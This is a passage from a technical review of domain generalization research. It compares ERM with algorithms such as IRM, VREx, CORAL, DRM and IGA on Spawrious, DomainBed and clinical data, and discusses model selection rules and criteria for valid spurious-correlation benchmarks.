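All four algorithms tie at about 10% under the usual rule. With the balanced validation set, VREx leads ERM by 19 points, although both are trained as before. So there is a real difference between them that doesn't show up under the usual rule. When the training data are balanced too, ERM does at least as well as the others, presumably because little spurious correlation is left for their penalties to remove.

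ERM's 30.7% is close to the 30.0% it reached in DomainBed when researchers picked models using labeled test data. Better selection can't improve ERM's result much, because researchers can only choose among the models training produced. IRM reached 65.2% when they used test data, so the balanced validation set recovers only about half of IRM's possible gain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for selecting models. By that standard, DRM's validation set is part of the method and the comparison with ERM is fair. But measuring what the training method contributes requires running every algorithm with the same selection rule, as in the table above.

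Training-domain validation does more harm when ignoring the spurious feature lowers ID accuracy more. In Colored MNIST, a model that ignores color loses ten points of ID accuracy. In Spawrious, where every method reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy, a model that ignores the background loses almost none, so training-domain validation barely penalizes it.

### Results on tests with a reversed correlation

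Lynch and colleagues used training-domain validation on Spawrious and still found large differences between algorithms. The table gives averages over the six settings for two network sizes.

| Algorithm | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| IRM | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| CausIRL | 70.5 | 77.2 |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9 | 70.2 |

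CORAL leads ERM by more than seven points with either network, compared with 0.9 points in DomainBed. Like CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE penalize differences in feature distributions across domains. CORAL's larger lead is the best evidence that some of the algorithms resist spurious correlations and that DomainBed's averages hide this.

The rest of the ranking is less stable. MMD-AAE is the best method on the small network but ties with ERM on the larger one, while IRM moves from last place to just above ERM. Lynch and colleagues tuned the methods on two of the six settings and reused those hyperparameters on the other four, which may explain some of the changes. Results also vary widely between settings. With the larger network, IRM beats ERM by 15 points in the medium many-to-many setting and loses to it by 8 in the easy one.

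The clinical evidence is less favorable to the algorithms. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with seven alternatives on two tasks. The first was to predict which of 30,680 intensive care patients would die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours. The models were trained on patients from three regions of the United States and tested on patients from the South. The second was to find disease in chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital after training on two American collections.

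They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

On the unaltered data, no alternative consistently beat ERM. For the intensive care patients, there was no drop in performance to correct, since ERM scored 0.879 in the South and a model trained on southern patients scored 0.852. On the X-rays, ERM scored 0.862 across eight diagnoses, below the 0.894 of a model trained at the Spanish hospital, but none of the seven alternatives scored higher than ERM.

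Zhang and colleagues then added a spurious correlation to the intensive care data by giving the model an extra input that matched the true outcome only some of the time. The average match rate in the training regions was 90%, 70% or 50%, and in the South it was always 10%. The table compares ERM with the best of the seven alternatives under two selection rules. The last two columns use a separate validation region where the extra input matches the outcome half of the time.

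| Reliability in training | ERM, training domains | Best alternative | ERM, validation region | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

ERM without the extra input scores about 0.87, so at 90% and 70% reliability, adding the input makes the model do much worse. This is very close to the definition of a well-specified split, with AUROC in place of accuracy. The alternatives to ERM recover only a small part of the loss. At 90% reliability, the best of them improves on ERM by 0.095, while changing the selection rule improves ERM by 0.373. The 0.095 is also an overestimate, because the best of the seven alternatives was picked after seeing the results.

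Zhang and colleagues conclude that the algorithms help only when the spurious correlation is extreme. IGA, which tries to make the predictor depend on the same features in every domain, had the highest score in two of the three rows under training-domain selection, but the lowest, 0.794, on the unaltered X-rays. A hospital that chose IGA to guard against extreme spurious correlations would get a worse predictor if its data had no such correlation.

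In another test, they removed patients so that most of the remaining men in the training regions died and most of the women survived, with the pattern reversed in the South. ERM scored 0.766 without the patient's sex as an input and 0.652 with it, so using the feature clearly hurts here too. The best alternative scored 0.782 without it and 0.657 with it, and no alternative was both fairer to the two sexes and more accurate overall.

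These results support the simplest explanation of the ties in DomainBed, that many of the algorithms don't work well. The Spawrious results support it less. One difference is that a dog's breed is visible in nearly every Spawrious image, so a network can identify it without using the background. Nobody can predict a patient's death that reliably from two days of data, so a model loses a lot of accuracy if it ignores a cue that is right 90% of the time. This would make training-domain selection especially harmful in the clinical tests, but the alternatives also gained little under the better selection rule.

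### Other explanations for ERM's strength

Some researchers think the algorithms fail because the training domains don't differ enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* makes this precise for a model with Gaussian features. Let γ measure how differently the spurious features behave in different domains, once the domain-general features are known. If γ is zero, no amount of data may be enough to tell the two kinds of feature apart. Otherwise, under some further conditions, the number of examples needed from each domain grows as

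n* ∝ k(d − k)/(|E|·γ²)

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k is the number of domain-general ones, and |E| is the number of domains. Doubling the number of domains halves n*, so the total number of examples stays the same. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, which may be why more than 200 training cameras in iWildCam didn't help IRM.

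The domains also have to differ in every respect that the algorithm should learn to ignore. If hospitals vary in how often they use chest tubes but all print the same marker on X-rays of very sick patients, an algorithm can learn to ignore the tube and still rely on the marker.

To check real data, the paper suggests computing each feature's correlation with the label in every domain, taking the difference between the highest and lowest values, and reporting the median difference over all features. The median is a risky choice because, if only one feature in a hundred is spurious, the median can be close to zero however much that feature's correlation changes.

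Zhang and colleagues found that greater differences between training regions help, but they help ERM too. In one experiment, they added outcome-correlated noise to patients' weights, then made that correlation vary more between the training regions. AUROC rose from 0.388 to 0.556 for ERM and from 0.418 to 0.655 for RVP, a relative of VREx. When the correlation was twice as strong on average, the same change raised ERM's AUROC only from 0.209 to 0.244, and no alternative exceeded 0.281.

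There may also be spurious correlations that no realistic algorithm can remove. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* constructs problems where an exhaustive search could find the domain-general feature from a reasonable number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found it could also solve a problem assumed to be intractable. This worst-case result depends on that assumption, and it doesn't show whether finding such a feature in PACS or a set of hospital X-rays is this hard.

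An algorithm may also make its features invariant across the training domains but not on a new one. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) uses a score that can help check this. The score is the accuracy of the best classifier for guessing the domain from a network's features, computed within each class and then averaged, minus the accuracy of a random guess. A score of zero means the features contain no information about the domain beyond what the class provides. A high score on the training domains would mean the algorithm hasn't achieved invariance even there. Comparing this score with one for new domains requires care because the two sets of domains differ.

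A network can have a low score and still rely on the spurious feature. In the easy one-to-one setting of Spawrious, the backgrounds in the two training domains differ only in how many dogs are on the beach, so guessing the domain from the background alone is right at most 55% of the time. A network that used only the background would score 0.05 and then fail completely in the test.

Pretraining offers a different kind of explanation. If a network was pretrained on many sketches, testing it on sketches doesn't test it on a new domain, so a specialized algorithm may have little left to improve. Li and colleagues tested CLIP and EVA, two large pretrained vision models, by training only a linear classifier on their features.

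| Model and test | PACS (%) | Office-Home (%) | Colored MNIST (%) | CelebA, beards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ID | 96.3 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| ERM, OOD | 85.5 | 66.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| CLIP (large version), OOD | 98.4 | 88.3 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| EVA, OOD | 98.7 | 90.7 | 51.3 | 53.6 |
| DRM, OOD | 84.8 | 65.7 | 71.2 | 66.1 |

On PACS and Office-Home, the large models do better on unseen domains than ERM does on domains seen in training. On the two datasets with a reversed correlation, they do about as badly as ERM. Pretraining can teach a network what a sketched giraffe looks like, but a classifier trained on the network's features will still use color if color predicts the label in the training data.

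The results fit the idea that pretraining has already covered the test styles, but they don't establish it, because CLIP and EVA are also much larger than the ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues used for ERM. A smaller version of CLIP, built on a ResNet-50, scored only 64.1% on PACS. To separate the effect of pretraining data from that of model size, researchers would have to pretrain the same network twice, once with sketches and once without. Whatever the cause, a benchmark on which models reach 98% leaves little room to distinguish between algorithms.

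### Disagreement between purpose-built benchmarks

The best algorithm can differ even among datasets with a deliberate spurious correlation. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++. Across all methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated. Scores varied widely on both datasets, so the difference in rankings isn't due to one dataset being too easy.

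Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement within WILDS. That finding is weaker because the original WILDS comparison covered only four methods, ERM and three alternatives, and a correlation over so few methods can easily arise by chance.

They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: a network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. Bell and colleagues measure the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
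- Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- Convergent validity: a benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

To say which benchmarks are similar, they need a measure of how much the spurious correlation contributes to a task's difficulty. They train one network with ERM and another with a reweighted loss, in which each example counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compare how well the two networks predict the labels Y of the worst test group from its inputs X:

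K = log [P(Y | X, reweighted network) / P(Y | X, ERM network)]

K is zero when reweighting makes no difference to the worst group, and high when reweighting helps that group a lot. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation between bird and background in Waterbirds, and fell when they hid the backgrounds under noise.

Convergent validity is the rate at which the correlation between methods' scores on two benchmarks falls as the difference in the benchmarks' K grows. A value of 0.41 means that the correlation falls by 0.41 for every unit of difference in K.

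| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
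| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which tests whether networks rely on photo backgrounds, fails all three criteria. MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, fails only convergent validity. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so its spurious correlation contributes little to its difficulty. This may be why it ranks methods so differently from Waterbirds.

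K has a clear advantage over a line relating ID to OOD accuracy, because it compares two networks that should differ in how much they use the spurious feature. K is high for Waterbirds, where the line for average accuracy would have led us to reject a well-specified split. But the reweighting also gives rare classes more influence, so a high K can partly reflect class imbalance.

Convergent validity is harder to accept, because benchmarks with the same flaw would agree with each other and score well. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and the agreement between the two counts in favor of both. The convergent validity of MultiNLI is also doubtful, because it depends on comparing the benchmark's K with those of image benchmarks. Bell and colleagues say that values of K from language models and image models aren't comparable, and they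 leave CivilComments out of a later test for that reason.

For someone with a new dataset, they recommend computing its K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that does best there. They compared this with two other strategies, using the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO, or over the valid ones only, which was ReSample, a method that samples small groups more often. Choosing by closest K had or tied for the best worst-group accuracy on five of the eight test datasets.

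Counting wins overstates how well the recommendation works. Over the eight datasets, worst-group accuracy averages 71.8% with the closest-benchmark rule, 72.3% with ReSample and 71.5% with Group DRO. The rule did especially badly on MetaShift, scoring 7.7 points below ReSample. Dropping invalid benchmarks before averaging seems worthwhile, but matching on K hasn't yet shown a further benefit.

### Choosing and reporting tests

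Salaudeen and colleagues suggest keeping splits without a strong linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. This takes little extra work when many trained models are already available, but it would discard most of Spawrious and could keep splits where the relationship is weak only because of random variation or repetitive images. A better check is to train one model with the suspected feature and one without it, as Zhang and colleagues did with the patient's sex. If the first model does better ID and worse OOD, the split penalizes using the feature. Image features can't be removed by deleting a column of data, but reweighting the groups is a rough substitute.

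Both versions of this check require someone to name the feature in advance, and reweighting also requires a label for it on every training example. Wrong labels make K less reliable. A line doesn't require these labels, so it may still help in deciding which datasets without them to examine more closely.

Reporting every split takes almost no extra work, since researchers compute these scores anyway, and it would have shown DRM's 60-point gain at once. But researchers could read too much into single splits. On one camera location in Terra Incognita, ERM scores 49.8% in DomainBed's results and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, scores 59.6%. But ERM's score there has a reported uncertainty of 4.4 points, and Mixup's lead over the whole dataset is only 1.8 points. With 13 alternatives and 31 splits there are 403 comparisons with ERM, so about 20 would pass a 5% significance test by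 chance even if all the algorithms were equally good. Researchers should therefore decide which splits matter before they see the results, and repeat the training runs on those splits more than three times.

Worst-group accuracy reveals failures that an average hides, but it depends on small samples. For the 180 test images of blond men in CelebA, the standard error at 85% accuracy is 2.7 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods. Someone also has to label the groups, and the score covers only the groups they thought of. If a method uses group labels in training, its lead over ERM reflects that extra information as well as the algorithm. The fairest comparison gives every method the same group labels for model selection, as Bell and colleagues did, and includes simple baselines that use group labels in training, such as ReSample.

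Natural experiments, such as the change in X-ray practice during a pandemic, avoid the objection that researchers invented the correlation. They are hard to find, and each provides only one or two splits. They also need checking, because a plausible shift may not lower performance, as with the southern intensive care patients. Checking this requires enough labeled data from the new hospital to train a model there, and showing that a spurious feature caused the drop takes more work.

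All of these choices can bias a comparison. A benchmark that must make ERM fail tends to favor methods that differ from ERM, and a good score on it can't show how often ERM fails in practice. How researchers build the correlation also favors particular methods. Colored MNIST varies the strength of the correlation across training domains, and IRM and DRM need that variation. The one-to-one settings of Spawrious change only how often each background appears, which CORAL can detect and IRM can't. DRM might do poorly there too, because the beach is the only background that helps to identify the domain, so DRM's pairs won't necessarily break the link between the desert and bulldogs.

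A fair suite would include both constructions, along with ordinary splits on which the spurious feature remains useful. Researchers could then report the gain on the well-specified splits next to the loss on the others. On DomainBed, DRM gains 59.7 points on the reversed digits and has no average loss on the other six datasets. In the clinical study, IGA gains 0.095 in AUROC under the strongest correlation and loses 0.068 on unaltered X-rays. Whether that trade is worthwhile for a hospital depends on how likely it thinks a correlation in its data is to reverse.
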